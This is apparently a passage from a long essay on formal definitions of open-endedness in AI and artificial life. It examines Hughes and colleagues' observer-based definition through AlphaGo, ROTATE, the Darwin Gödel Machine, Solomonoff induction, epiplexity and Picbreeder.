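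The observer's memory can also limit open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues imagine a person reading Wikipedia articles in order of increasing difficulty. Once their memory is full, the reader starts to forget old articles, and someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule. More reading no longer helps, so the articles stop being learnable. Under the 2023 definition, forgetting could have the opposite effect, since a forgetful observer might keep finding the same two pictures new. If the reader keeps to a narrow subject such as elliptic curve cryptography, they run out of articles before their memory is full, so the articles stop being novel instead.

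In the compression version of the definition, the observer encodes each artifact as a string of 0s and 1s, using what it has learned from earlier artifacts. The artifacts are novel if there is always a later one that needs a longer code, and learnable if seeing more earlier artifacts always shortens the code for a given artifact. Hughes and colleagues conjecture that this version is equivalent to the main definition under suitable conditions.

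This version's conditions would be demanding because a code has a whole number of bits, so each further artifact must shorten the observer's code for every later one by at least one bit. Between seeing 1 artifact and seeing 99, the observer's code for artifact 100 must get shorter 98 times, so it must start with at least 98 bits. But after 100 coin tosses the walker can be in only 101 places, and 7 bits are enough to tell them apart. The walk therefore fails this version for any observer with an efficient code, although it meets the main definition. The row of 0s and 1s also fails, since one bit is enough for any symbol. Both would pass again if we averaged ideal code lengths, which can be fractions such as 0.47 bits.

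The code may also discard detail, as long as the decoded artifact stays close enough to the original. The observer decides how to measure closeness and how much error to tolerate, so this version also depends on what the observer cares about. Hughes and colleagues propose comparing code lengths across all levels of tolerance instead of relying on one, but they do not specify the exact form of the comparison.

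**Probability.** Hughes and colleagues also propose what they call a weaker and more practical form of learnability. The chance that a longer history leaves the observer no better off must be below some small number δ:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\ell(t',T) \ge \ell(t,T)\big) < \delta.$$

The random walk meets the original condition but fails this one, so this one is not weaker. Suppose an observer predicts artifact 20 after seeing 10 artifacts and again after seeing 11. Nine tosses remain after artifact 11, and since nine is odd, the walker must end up either above or below its position at that point. Step 11 is equally likely to have gone in the same direction as this later net movement, which makes the second prediction better, or in the opposite direction, which makes it worse. The chance of no improvement is therefore exactly one half, which is too high to count as "unlikely". For the row of symbols,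 the chance approaches one half as the symbol to be predicted gets further away.

So the probabilistic version excludes both dull systems whenever δ is a constant below one half. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether δ should be constant or depend on the artifacts being compared. If δ could rise towards one half for distant artifacts, the definition might no longer exclude the row.

### The four questions

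The definition allows an end state but doesn't name one. The robot's target speeds of 5, 7.5, 8.75, 9.375 and so on approach 10 metres per second. After seeing only the first target, an observer who always expects the latest speed to repeat is wrong by 2.5, 3.75 and 4.375 about the next three. After seeing three targets, the same observer is wrong by only 0.625 about the fourth. The speeds are therefore both novel and learnable to this observer, even though they approach a definite value. An observer who works out the rule makes no errors, so the speeds are neither novel nor learnable to that observer.

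A system with a limited domain can still qualify under this definition, though not under the 2023 one, since two symbols can be enough. In practice, the limits can still end novelty. Hughes and colleagues expect POET, a program that evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that tackle them, to level off once its agents can handle every terrain the program can represent.

In the 2024 definition, the observer's model changes with every artifact, but the scoring rule, called the loss function, has to stay the same. This is stricter than the 2023 definition, which allows observers to change their minds about what counts as new. People's interests often shift as they watch, and under the 2024 definition a person whose interests have shifted is, strictly speaking, a different observer.

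The loss does not influence the system, because Hughes and colleagues require that the observer cannot intervene. They treat proxy observers separately. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) calls the definition behavioural, since it concerns only what the system produces and how that looks to an observer.

For the same reason, the definition cannot show that a system has no goal. Hughes and colleagues' first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, a program trained to win at Go. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) adopts the definition and says that open-ended AI systems do not optimise a fixed, explicit objective, but this does not follow from the definition. Meeting the definition also does not guarantee progress towards any goal. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) objects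 that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable policies without performing any better.

The observer sets the loss. Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers because they want AI to produce things that people value, but their formulas allow any observer. Critics who say that the target has moved into the observer are right that the standard lies with the observer and that it decides which systems count as open-ended. To show that the standard is also the system's target, they would have to show that the system itself uses it, as ROTATE uses its regret score.

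## AlphaGo judged by an expert, an average player and a perfect player

Hughes and colleagues choose AlphaGo as their first example of an open-ended system, although its training rewarded only winning at Go. Two Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A group of stones comes off the board when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it.

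The artifacts are AlphaGo's successive policies, each a rule for choosing a move in any position. AlphaGo improved its policy through self-play. In outline, the program plays against a copy of itself and looks ahead before each move, often finding a better one than the policy would have chosen alone. Training makes the policy more likely to choose these better moves and the moves that led to wins. The program then plays against the improved policy and repeats the cycle. Because the opponent changes while the reward stays the same, a policy that beat an earlier opponent may lose to a later one.

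Policies can also differ greatly in strength. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that one version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0 in 2017. A few months later, that version lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero, which had started from the rules alone and learned by playing itself.

### Three observers, three verdicts

Hughes and colleagues' first observer is an expert. After enough training, AlphaGo wins with moves that professionals would hardly ever play. The best-known example is move 37 in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. Hughes and colleagues add that people who study AlphaGo's play can win more often against it, while training keeps producing policies that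 beat even those people. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the policies are novel to the expert and that the expert can learn from them.

The example for the other two observers is AlphaZero, a later program that also learned by self-play. An average player finds its policies surprising earlier in training than an expert does. At some point the play becomes so unusual that the average player can't work out how to improve by studying it, so the policies stop being learnable for that player.

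The perfect player knows a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, and predicts how often each AlphaZero policy will win against it. Hughes and colleagues say that this observer never finds a policy novel. For example, if the perfect player wins every game, it can correctly predict a win rate of zero for every policy.

Saying that a perfect player wins every game is a slight simplification. Under the usual scoring rules Go has no draws, so one colour has a forced win, and a strong enough policy playing that colour could beat even a perfect player. But if the players alternate colours, no policy can win more than half its games against a perfect player, who therefore knows the maximum win rate in advance.

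The verdicts also depend on what each observer predicts. A perfect player who predicted moves instead of results could still be surprised, because many positions have several winning moves and knowing a perfect strategy doesn't tell you which of them AlphaZero will choose. An expert who predicted only results would soon expect to lose every game, and would nearly always be right. Hughes and colleagues describe the expert's surprise in terms of moves and the expert's learning in terms of win rate, but their definition requires the same loss function for both.

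### What professionals learned

Hughes and colleagues cite *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin and colleagues, 2023) to support the claim that people can improve their win rate against AlphaGo. Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a freely available superhuman program, to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the move KataGo preferred. This required 58 billion simulated game patterns. They found that professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. Moves that nobody had played before in the same sequence also became more common and became associated with better decisions.

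The games were between humans, so the study doesn't show that anyone won more often against AlphaGo. Such an improvement would also be hard to detect. The highest human rating in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) is below 3,900, compared with 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. Taken at face value, that gap implies that the human would win about one game in 1,600.

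A natural experiment provides better evidence that the programs caused the improvement in human play. *Computers and chess masters* reports that players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. It also reports that the average quality of professionals' moves rose by about two percentage points and levelled off in less than two years.

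A program doesn't explain its moves, so how much you learn from it may depend on how good you already are. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied corner openings, the first eight moves played in a corner of the board. By 2021, the ten most common openings made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Both figures had been below 5% in 2003. Choi and colleagues infer that stronger players learn more from the programs. This fits the contrast between the expert and the average player, although even the bottom tenth were professionals, and copying an opening is easier than understanding it.

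Other researchers disagree about how deep the change was. Beheim analysed 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024. The mix of first and second moves shifted sharply in 2018, but the yearly rate of change then returned to its level before AlphaGo. When he compared the first 50 moves of games, he found no new families of openings. A contributor to the online discussion *how go players disempower themselves to ai* argues that all the improvement comes before move 60, where players can repeat memorised computer moves.

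Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked beyond the opening and measured how strongly the fates of different groups of stones depend on one another over the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026. This interdependence peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. But the rise began around 2008, so AlphaGo can't be the whole cause. More complicated play is also not necessarily better, and Cerioli and colleagues found that human errors still became more frequent as fights accumulated in the late middlegame.

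So professionals probably did learn from superhuman programs, at least about openings. But the definition also requires that each additional policy an expert sees make every later policy easier to predict. You could test this by showing professionals policies from successive stages of training and asking them to predict the moves of later ones. These studies instead compared human play before and after finished programs became available. If professionals have now learned all they can from the programs, they are in the same position as Hughes and colleagues' average player, and further policies are no longer learnable to them.

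### A weakness that training missed

A program can surprise experts for years and still leave simple parts of the game unexplored. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program to beat KataGo. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. The attack worked even when KataGo's search made ten million visits to possible positions before each move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to use the attack without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

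KataGo's developer then added examples of such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65% of games against the updated program at 4,096 visits per move. Another attacker won 56% against a later version at 65,536 visits. Human players can easily handle the positions involved.

Hughes and colleagues discuss the original attack and accept that novelty and learnability "give no guarantee of coverage". Self-play rewards a policy for beating the opponents it meets in training, and those opponents didn't exploit the ring. The attack also undermines the claim that later policies beat even people who have studied earlier ones. A person who knows the attack can beat programs that no professional could otherwise beat.

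### ROTATE: a score that is also the observer's standard

*ROTATE*, the teammate-generating program from the last section, identifies the observer as the agent it trains. Its score is mainly that agent's regret, meaning how much worse the agent does with a teammate than the teammate's ideal partner would.

Regret alone encourages teammates to ruin the game whenever they recognise that they are playing with the agent. The researchers tested this in a small game in which either player could end play at a loss to both. In more than a third of the game's 341 unfinished states, teammates trained on a simple version of regret almost always ended play. ROTATE's full score also rewards a teammate for how well it could do with an ideal partner, starting from many different points in the game, and its teammates almost never ended play this way. The designers therefore chose a score that favours teammates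 who are difficult for the agent but still competent.

The researchers measured the agent's performance but did not test the definition's conditions directly. Their evidence of learnability is that the agent improved over time with a fixed set of 9 to 13 test teammates per task, but the definition concerns the generated teammates. They did not measure novelty. A direct test would freeze the agent after one round and pair it with the teammates from every later round.

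The researchers plotted the regret that each new teammate caused the latest agent, and its peak declined over time in most tasks. This doesn't refute novelty, because the agent was improving and the definition concerns a frozen agent. But in one task, set in a kitchen where each player has everything needed to cook alone, regret stayed below zero after the eighth round, meaning that the new teammates did worse with partners trained specially for them than with the agent. The researchers attribute this partly to the agent's improvement and partly to too little training in each round. A program designed to maximise regret may therefore fail to find a teammate that causes any.

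### The Darwin Gödel Machine: a score with no named observer

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a program that rewrites its own code. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead:

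1. The program starts with an archive containing one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that tells the model how to work and which tools it can use.
2. It picks a parent from the archive. An agent with a higher test score is more likely to be picked, and one that already has many working offspring is less likely, but every agent keeps some chance.
3. The parent examines records of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code.
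4. The new agent takes a coding test. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The score is the share of tasks an agent solves on one of two standard sets of programming problems, SWE-bench or Polyglot. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks used to test it, up from 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same during each run, so these gains came from better tools and working methods.

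Keeping weaker agents helped. In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, two agents scored lower than their parents before scores rose again. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest working agent, the program did worse. Lehman and Stanley claimed the same advantage for novelty search, but this program gets it while still favouring high scores. It doesn't measure how new an agent is, and it steers towards neglected agents only by favouring those with fewer offspring.

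Zhang and colleagues cite the 2024 definition, but they don't name an observer for their own program or measure how well anyone could predict its agents. They use "open-ended exploration" to mean the archive and the way the program picks parents, neither of which the program can change. Their program is not yet truly open-ended by the standard in their conclusion, where they suggest letting the tasks evolve too, so that self-improvement would no longer depend on a single objective, "as in true open-ended processes".

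Later versions change different parts of this design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which adds a score for an agent's whole line of descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes *Hyperagents*, in which the program can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. The paper calls the result "fully open-ended", but the evidence it mentions is better performance across domains, which again doesn't show whether any observer finds the products novel and learnable.

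### Can a system with a fixed reward qualify?

Meeting the 2024 definition can't show that a system has no goal, because the definition depends only on what the system produces. None of the evidence above proves that AlphaGo meets the definition, but this point holds either way. Suppose that a program with no objective produces a sequence that qualifies. We could build a second program that earns a reward for reproducing it item by item. An observer who judged only the artifacts would have to give both programs the same verdict, although the second has an explicit target at every step.

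This is a problem for anyone who uses Hughes and colleagues' definition to answer the objection about hidden goals. It doesn't contradict Hughes and colleagues themselves, because they write only that open-ended systems "often" lack well-defined objectives.

Defenders can reply that a fixed reward may still produce an unending sequence of surprises. The reward for winning doesn't specify any particular move, and in self-play the policy that earns it keeps changing because the opponent keeps changing. Similarly, the formula in novelty search stays fixed while the behaviours that score well change.

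However, a changing opponent isn't enough to keep a program's play surprising. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always learns to beat its previous policy goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. In a game where the player who names the larger number wins, each new policy can name a larger number than the last, so the policies never repeat and none of them is best, but the program is only counting. Both games have the same fixed reward as Go, so what that reward leads to depends on the game.

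The reply therefore succeeds against a critic who thinks that a fixed reward must make a system predictable or bring it to a stop. On this view, the target remains, but pursuing it can still produce new and interesting things. Zhu and Van Roy later went further and included a reward in their definition of open-endedness.

### Where the scores lead

The rules of Go imply an end state, a perfect strategy that no policy could improve on, though nobody knows what it looks like. Each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, so there are at most 3³⁶¹ (about 10¹⁷²) arrangements of stones. Hughes and colleagues' perfect player is an observer who already knows the perfect strategy. AlphaGo can surprise an expert for a long time only because both are far from perfect play.

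The Darwin Gödel Machine's score also has a ceiling of 100% of the tasks. For ROTATE, the ideal end would be an agent that does as well with every competent teammate as that teammate's best partner could, but such an agent may not exist. ROTATE gives the example of two players who must each fetch one of two objects and succeed only if they fetch different ones. If one possible teammate always takes the first object and another always takes the second, no agent that must choose at the same time as its teammate can do perfectly with both.

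People chose the fixed scoring rule that steers each of the three systems. AlphaGo's designers decided to reward winning, but the rules that define a win are many centuries old. Hughes and colleagues say that people find AlphaGo's policies novel and learnable largely because people invented the game. Their explanation supports the critics who say the target lies in the design of the domain.

AlphaGo's target is harder to locate in the human observer. An expert's surprise at move 37 had no effect on the training that produced the move, and replacing the expert with an average player would not have changed any of the policies. Hughes and colleagues point out that AlphaGo can also be its own proxy observer, because it plays against its own policy and learns from what the search discovers. In ROTATE, too, the observer is part of the system, and its regret influences which teammates come next.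 There, the critics are right that the observer's standard is also the target.

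## An ideal predictor as the observer

An expert, an average player and a perfect player can reach three different verdicts on the same Go program. If they disagreed only because some of them predict badly, we could defer to whoever predicts best. Hughes and colleagues suggest a version of this. They leave open whether all "reasonable" observers would judge the same systems to be open-ended, but say that these observers would eventually agree if "reasonable" means that their predictions eventually follow something close to Solomonoff induction.

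### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff began to develop around 1960, is a method for predicting a sequence without knowing what kind of rule produces it. Suppose a machine has printed 010101. One program that fits this output alternates forever. Another alternates for six symbols and then prints only 1s, and infinitely many others fit too. The method combines the predictions of all these programs, giving shorter programs more weight. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a 20-bit program has about a thousand times the weight of a 30-bit one. A program that switches after six symbols is longer because it has to specify when to switch, so the method predicts that 0 is more likely to come next.

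Some programs give probabilities instead of definite predictions. In general, the method gives a sequence x the probability

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x),$$

where ν runs over every computable rule for assigning probabilities to sequences, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for that rule.

The predictions improve because the true rule μ is one of the terms in the sum. The other terms can't be negative, so

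$$\xi(x)\ \ge\ 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x).$$

The method therefore always gives what happens at least a fixed share of its true probability. A predictor that kept making avoidable errors would eventually fall below that share, so these errors must shrink toward zero. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes this convergence of "subjective" to "objective" probabilities as Solomonoff's major result. The convergence is also central to the agreement argument, because if two observers' probabilities both approach the true ones, they also approach each other.

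The weights depend on the programming language. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that for any string, however complex, somebody could design a language in which a one-bit program prints it. But a program in one language will run in another if we add a translator. If the translators between two languages are each 200 bits long, the lengths of a string's shortest programs in the two languages differ by at most 200 bits. Predictors that use different languages may therefore take longer to agree, but they will still agree eventually.

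### Same odds, different stakes

Solomonoff induction supplies probabilities, but the 2024 definition also needs a loss function, which Hughes and colleagues use to represent the observer's interests. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* treats the loss as a separate input and gives a medical example. After a test, a patient has a 10% chance of cancer. The loss is 1 for missing a cancer and 0.01 for treating a healthy patient. Predicting cancer then has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, compared with 0.1 for predicting no cancer, so "cancer" is the better prediction even though it is probably wrong. If the loss for needless treatment were 0.2, predicting cancer would have an expected loss of 0.18, and "no cancer" would be the better prediction. Two doctors with these different losses would therefore act differently even if they agreed on the probability of cancer.

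Ideal predictors can disagree about open-endedness, as the two observers of the random walk did. A newcomer using Solomonoff induction would come to the same probabilities as they did, but would still have to choose whether to score positions or steps.

The observers may also agree too late, because the 2024 formulas have to hold at every time t, including early times when the observers' predictions still differ. For example, someone who discovers a system's rule after a year ends up making the same predictions as someone who knew it from the start, but only the person who discovered it had anything to learn.

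### A budget of surprise

Ideal predictors of a deterministic system agree in the long run, but this agreement doesn't help the definition. The calculations here are not in Hughes and colleagues' paper.

Measure the surprise of each symbol in bits, with the same logarithmic loss as for the row of 0s and 1s, so that a symbol with probability one half costs 1 bit and a certain one costs nothing. Over a whole sequence, probabilities multiply and so surprises add up. A deterministic system has only one possible output, to which the true rule gives probability 1. The inequality above then limits the total:

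$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}-\log_2 \xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;=\;-\log_2\xi(x_{1:n})\;\le\;K(\mu).$$

If a generator's shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the ideal predictor's total surprise never exceeds 1,000 bits, however long the generator runs. The predictor can give the correct next symbol a probability of 50% or less at most 1,000 times, and 90% or less at most about 6,600 times. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives a related bound: the probabilities the predictor gives to wrong symbols add up to at most K(μ) × ln 2, or about 693 here. If the generator produces pictures, the total surprise across all of them is still at most 1,000 bits.

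This limit applies to an observer who keeps learning, whereas the novelty condition concerns one who stops at time t and predicts artifacts far ahead. Predicting every artifact up to and including a distant one includes predicting the distant one, so the stopped observer's surprise at it can't exceed the total surprise it would have had between t and that artifact if it had kept learning. If the limit is 1,000 bits and the observer has already had 990 bits of surprise by time t, its surprise at any later artifact is at most 10 bits. The remaining surprise shrinks towards zero as t increases.

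Strictly speaking, the novelty condition can survive even this, because it requires only that errors keep rising, by however little. Suppose a machine prints nothing but 0s. An observer gives probability one half to "0s forever" and spreads the other half over machines that switch permanently to 1s, with probability 1/(2n(n+1)) for a switch at place n. The further ahead the observer looks, the more likely a switch becomes, so later places are always harder to predict. Each further 0 makes a switch before any given place less likely, so the row is also learnable. A machine that only prints 0s is thus open-ended for this observer. But the amounts are tiny:

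| 0s seen so far | Highest chance of a 1 at any later place | Upper limit on surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 in 11 | 0.14 |
| 99 | 1 in 101 | 0.014 |
| 999 | 1 in 1,001 | 0.0014 |

If we require some minimum surprise, say 0.01 bits, novelty ends after 143 zeros. Whatever the minimum, an ideal predictor also eventually stops finding novelty in any deterministic computable system. The choice of loss function hardly matters in the long run, as long as correct predictions have zero loss and the loss from any single error has a fixed upper limit. Ideal observers therefore agree about these systems, since none of them finds anything noticeably new after a while.

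An ideal predictor would come to foresee the moves AlphaZero actually makes, including its mistakes, if AlphaZero's training drew its random choices from an ordinary random-number program with a fixed seed. The perfect Go player, by contrast, knows only the best strategy. Experts can't foresee AlphaZero's moves this way, so they can be surprised for much longer.

### If the system is random

A random system has no such limit on total surprise. The inequality then gives

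$$-\log_2\xi(x_{1:n})\;\le\;K(\mu)-\log_2\mu(x_{1:n}),$$

where the last term is the surprise of somebody who already knows the rule. If a 1,000-bit program prints the results of a million fair coin tosses, the ideal predictor's surprise can reach 1,001,000 bits. Nobody could have avoided a million of these, and only the remaining 1,000 can come from ignorance of the rule.

So the random walk stays novel to an ideal predictor that scores positions. If we subtract the unavoidable uncertainty, as Hughes and colleagues suggest doing in practice, the remaining novelty is limited again. But this may remove too much. In evolution, a chance mutation can survive in every descendant for a billion years. No observer could have predicted the mutation, but anyone who has seen it can predict the descendants better. The subtraction discards this kind of novelty along with the noise.

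Leaving the observer out doesn't avoid the limit either. *Zipf's law, unbounded complexity and open-ended evolution* (2016) calls a process open-ended if the complexity of its history, suitably normalised, always increases. Complexity here means the length of the shortest program that prints the history. For the 1,000-bit generator, that program contains little more than the generator and a stopping point, which adds only about 40 bits after a billion symbols. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) uses measures that give random strings a low value. It finds that a computable system can sustain strong open-ended evolution only if some questions about its behaviour are undecidable, meaning no program can answer them in every case.

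### Observers that could exist

Nobody can carry out Solomonoff induction, because it adds up infinitely many programs and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce more output. Hughes and colleagues ask only for "something approximating" it. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) examines how much the approximation matters for a predictor that falls short of the ideal by at most η bits in total, averaged over systems according to their Solomonoff weights. Its average extra error is of the order of η, but on a particular system with complexity K it can be of the order of η × 2^K.

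The proof uses an opening stretch of symbols to which the ideal predictor assigns a very low probability but which one system is certain to produce. Suppose that probability is one in a million. An approximate predictor can replace its next 10,000 forecasts after this stretch with "fifty-fifty", and this adds at most 0.01 bits to its loss on average, because the stretch hardly ever occurs. On the system that produces the stretch, the same change adds 5,000 to the total squared error. If that system's weight is also about one in a million, the ideal predictor's own total is at most about 14. So two observers who are both nearly ideal on average can disagree for a very long time about one complex system, the kind people most want to call open-ended.

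Over an unlimited run, no computable observer has a finite average shortfall from the ideal predictor. For any prediction program, we can build a machine that runs it and then prints whichever symbol, 0 or 1, the program rates less likely. The machine is deterministic and only slightly more complex than the program, so an ideal predictor would soon foresee its output. But the program's surprise is at least 1 bit at every symbol, so its total error is infinite. By Li and Teng's theorem, a predictor with a finite average shortfall would have a finite total error on every computable system.

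Defenders of the agreement argument could require only that observers approximate the ideal predictor on the system they are judging. Observers who all learned the system this well would agree with one another, but if the system is deterministic, they would agree that it no longer produces anything noticeably new to them.

### Structure for a limited observer

Lasting novelty in a deterministic system therefore requires an observer with limits. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measure information for observers with limited computing time. One of their examples is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. If the generator turns a 1,000-bit seed into a million bits, an ideal predictor's surprise is at most 1,000 bits plus the length of the generator's program. Finzi and colleagues prove that for observers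 restricted to polynomial time (methods whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length), the uncertainty is close to the full million bits. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, as cryptographers generally believe.

For this observer, the string is no better than a noisy television. An observer's limits can keep surprise going without making anything learnable.

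Finzi and colleagues therefore separate structure from noise. Among all programs that run within the time limit T, they look for the program P that gives the shortest total description of the data X:

$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P}\Big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big]\Big\}.$$

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. They call the length of the best program "epiplexity" and the remaining bits "time-bounded entropy". The pseudorandom string has almost no epiplexity, because a limited observer can do no better than a tiny program that treats every string as equally likely.

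To predict the Game of Life, an observer with unlimited time only has to run the short rule for updating cells. A limited observer can't run it far enough, and does better by learning what kinds of object appear on the grid and how they move. Describing these can take a longer program than the rule, so a limited observer may learn more structure than the system's program contains. Finzi and colleagues use the same idea to explain how AlphaZero can learn so much from the short rules of a game and a short training algorithm.

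One rough way to estimate epiplexity is to train a neural network on the data and measure the area between its error curve and its final error. If the error averages half a bit above its final value for the first 10,000 symbols and then stays at that final value, the estimate is 5,000 bits.

Finzi and colleagues also prove, again under a cryptographic assumption, that epiplexity has no upper limit. Their proof guarantees only logarithmic growth, so each doubling of the data's length adds a fixed amount. It also concerns a series of separate data sets and doesn't construct any of them. It therefore doesn't show that a single system could keep giving a limited observer more to learn forever.

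An observer's computing time, prior knowledge and interests can each affect whether it judges a system open-ended. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies epiplexity to simulated market crises and points out that the learnable structure can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code. Finzi and colleagues leave open which structures are relevant to any particular task.

Engineers can build an observer's limits into a system. In *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026), a program called the Creator earns a reward based on how much a second program, the Appraiser, reduces its error after brief training on the Creator's output. The paper contrasts this reward with Shannon's measure of information, which rates pure noise highest, and with Kolmogorov's, which assumes unlimited computing power. The reward depends on what its particular Appraiser can learn quickly, so the observer's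 limits help determine what the system makes.

### The dispute over measurement

Artificial life researchers were arguing about the observer's role well before the 2024 definition. In a 2016 workshop talk, *The Role of Subjectivity in the Evaluation of Open-Endedness*, Stanley and Soros pointed out that interestingness is subjective. In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) agree that the word "interesting" makes their own main category of open-ended evolution vague and subjective, and they want to replace the word with something objective. They describe a study of patents in which an algorithm looks for clusters of related inventions as new patents arrive. New structure counts as interesting if it is statistically significant enough for the algorithm to detect. Anyone can repeat this measurement, but the algorithm is still an observer, and a more sensitive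 algorithm would count more structure as interesting.

In *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness* (2023), Stepney and Hickinbotham object to all general measures of open-endedness, arguing that an open-ended system will eventually move outside any model of its current behaviour, and so outside any measure based on that model. They examined eight long runs of Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which strings of code act on one another. The runs were meant to test whether spreading the strings over a space protects them from parasites. It did, and the arms race with the parasites also produced a range of innovations. Stepney and Hickinbotham started with measures that apply to any evolving system, but then had to develop others for particular innovations. They conclude that researchers should concentrate on the mechanisms behind open-endedness.

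*Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) presents this work alongside a more optimistic proposal by Channon. His procedure combines five methods of analysis and classifies a system by its trends in adaptive novelty, accumulated adaptive success, diversity and complexity. The field has not settled on either approach, and Soros and colleagues report that it still lacks a "gold-standard" measure.

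Hughes and colleagues disagree with Stepney and Hickinbotham, replying that open-endedness becomes objective once we fix the observer, since we can then prove theorems and run experiments, such as testing how well people predict a system's next artifacts. This partly meets the objection, because the observer's model can change as it learns. An ideal predictor would meet it more fully, since it already includes every computable model and no computable system could move outside them all.

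However, the loss function and the format of the artifacts have to stay fixed. Suppose an experimenter records only where each robot in a maze stops. If the robots invent a new way of walking, even a perfect predictor of stopping places won't reveal it. The experimenter would have to notice the new gait and start recording it, much as Stepney and Hickinbotham had to add measures for their parasites. Under the 2024 definition, this would mean choosing a new observer.

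### Does fixing the observer answer the objection?

Hughes and colleagues can answer critics who complain that open-endedness is a matter of opinion, because a fact can depend on the observer and still be objective. Chocolate, for example, is poisonous to dogs but, in ordinary amounts, not to people, and both facts are objective. Similarly, two researchers who disagree about whether a system is open-ended for a given student can settle the question by testing the student.

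Researchers can't settle which observer to use by testing, because a mouse, an engineer and an ideal predictor each give an objective result, and the results differ. A claim that a system is open-ended is incomplete unless the researcher names the observer, and it is worth very little if the researcher chose the observer after seeing which choice gives the desired verdict.

The critics' other complaint is that the system has a hidden target. Specifying the observer doesn't answer this, but it makes the complaint easier to test, because the critic now knows which loss function, computing limit and prior knowledge to look for inside the system. The Appraiser in *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* contains all three. No computer program can contain the exact standard of an ideal predictor, because no program can compute it.

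## Picbreeder: people choosing pictures without a set goal

A proxy observer can also be a person. On Picbreeder, a website that opened in August 2007, visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. The site set them no goal. Kenneth Stanley, one of the two inventors of novelty search, helped build it and has since used its pictures to argue that setting a goal can stop a search from reaching that goal.

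### Breeding a picture

A small neural network draws each picture. It takes a point's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the point's colour. Running the network at every point produces the whole picture.

In *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) chose five functions for the nodes of these networks: sine, cosine, a bell curve, an S-shaped curve, and one that passes its input on unchanged. These functions make some patterns easy to produce. A bell curve centred on zero has the same height at x = 3 and x = −3, so a node that applies it to x produces mirrored values on the left and right halves of the picture. The output of any later node that depends only on this one is symmetric too. A sine wave repeats, which gives stripes or rows of similar shapes.

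Breeding works like this:

1. The user starts from random networks or from a picture that somebody has already published. The site shows 15 pictures at a time.
2. The user picks one or more that appeal to them.
3. The program combines and mutates the chosen networks to make the next 15 pictures. A mutation changes the strength of some connections and occasionally adds a function or a connection, so the networks tend to grow.
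4. The user repeats this until they like a picture enough to publish it. Anyone can then continue breeding from it, while the original stays on the site.

Publication matters because a person breeding pictures alone usually gets tired and stops after 10 to 20 generations. The average published picture on Picbreeder came from a session of about 20 generations but had about 151 generations of ancestors in total, because 88.1% of pictures descended from an earlier published one.

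By August 2010, Picbreeder had more than 7,500 published pictures and more than 500 registered users. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley put the number of users at over 1,000 after seven years. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) used records of 9,758 pictures that users published before the site closed around 2016.

### A car that began as an alien face

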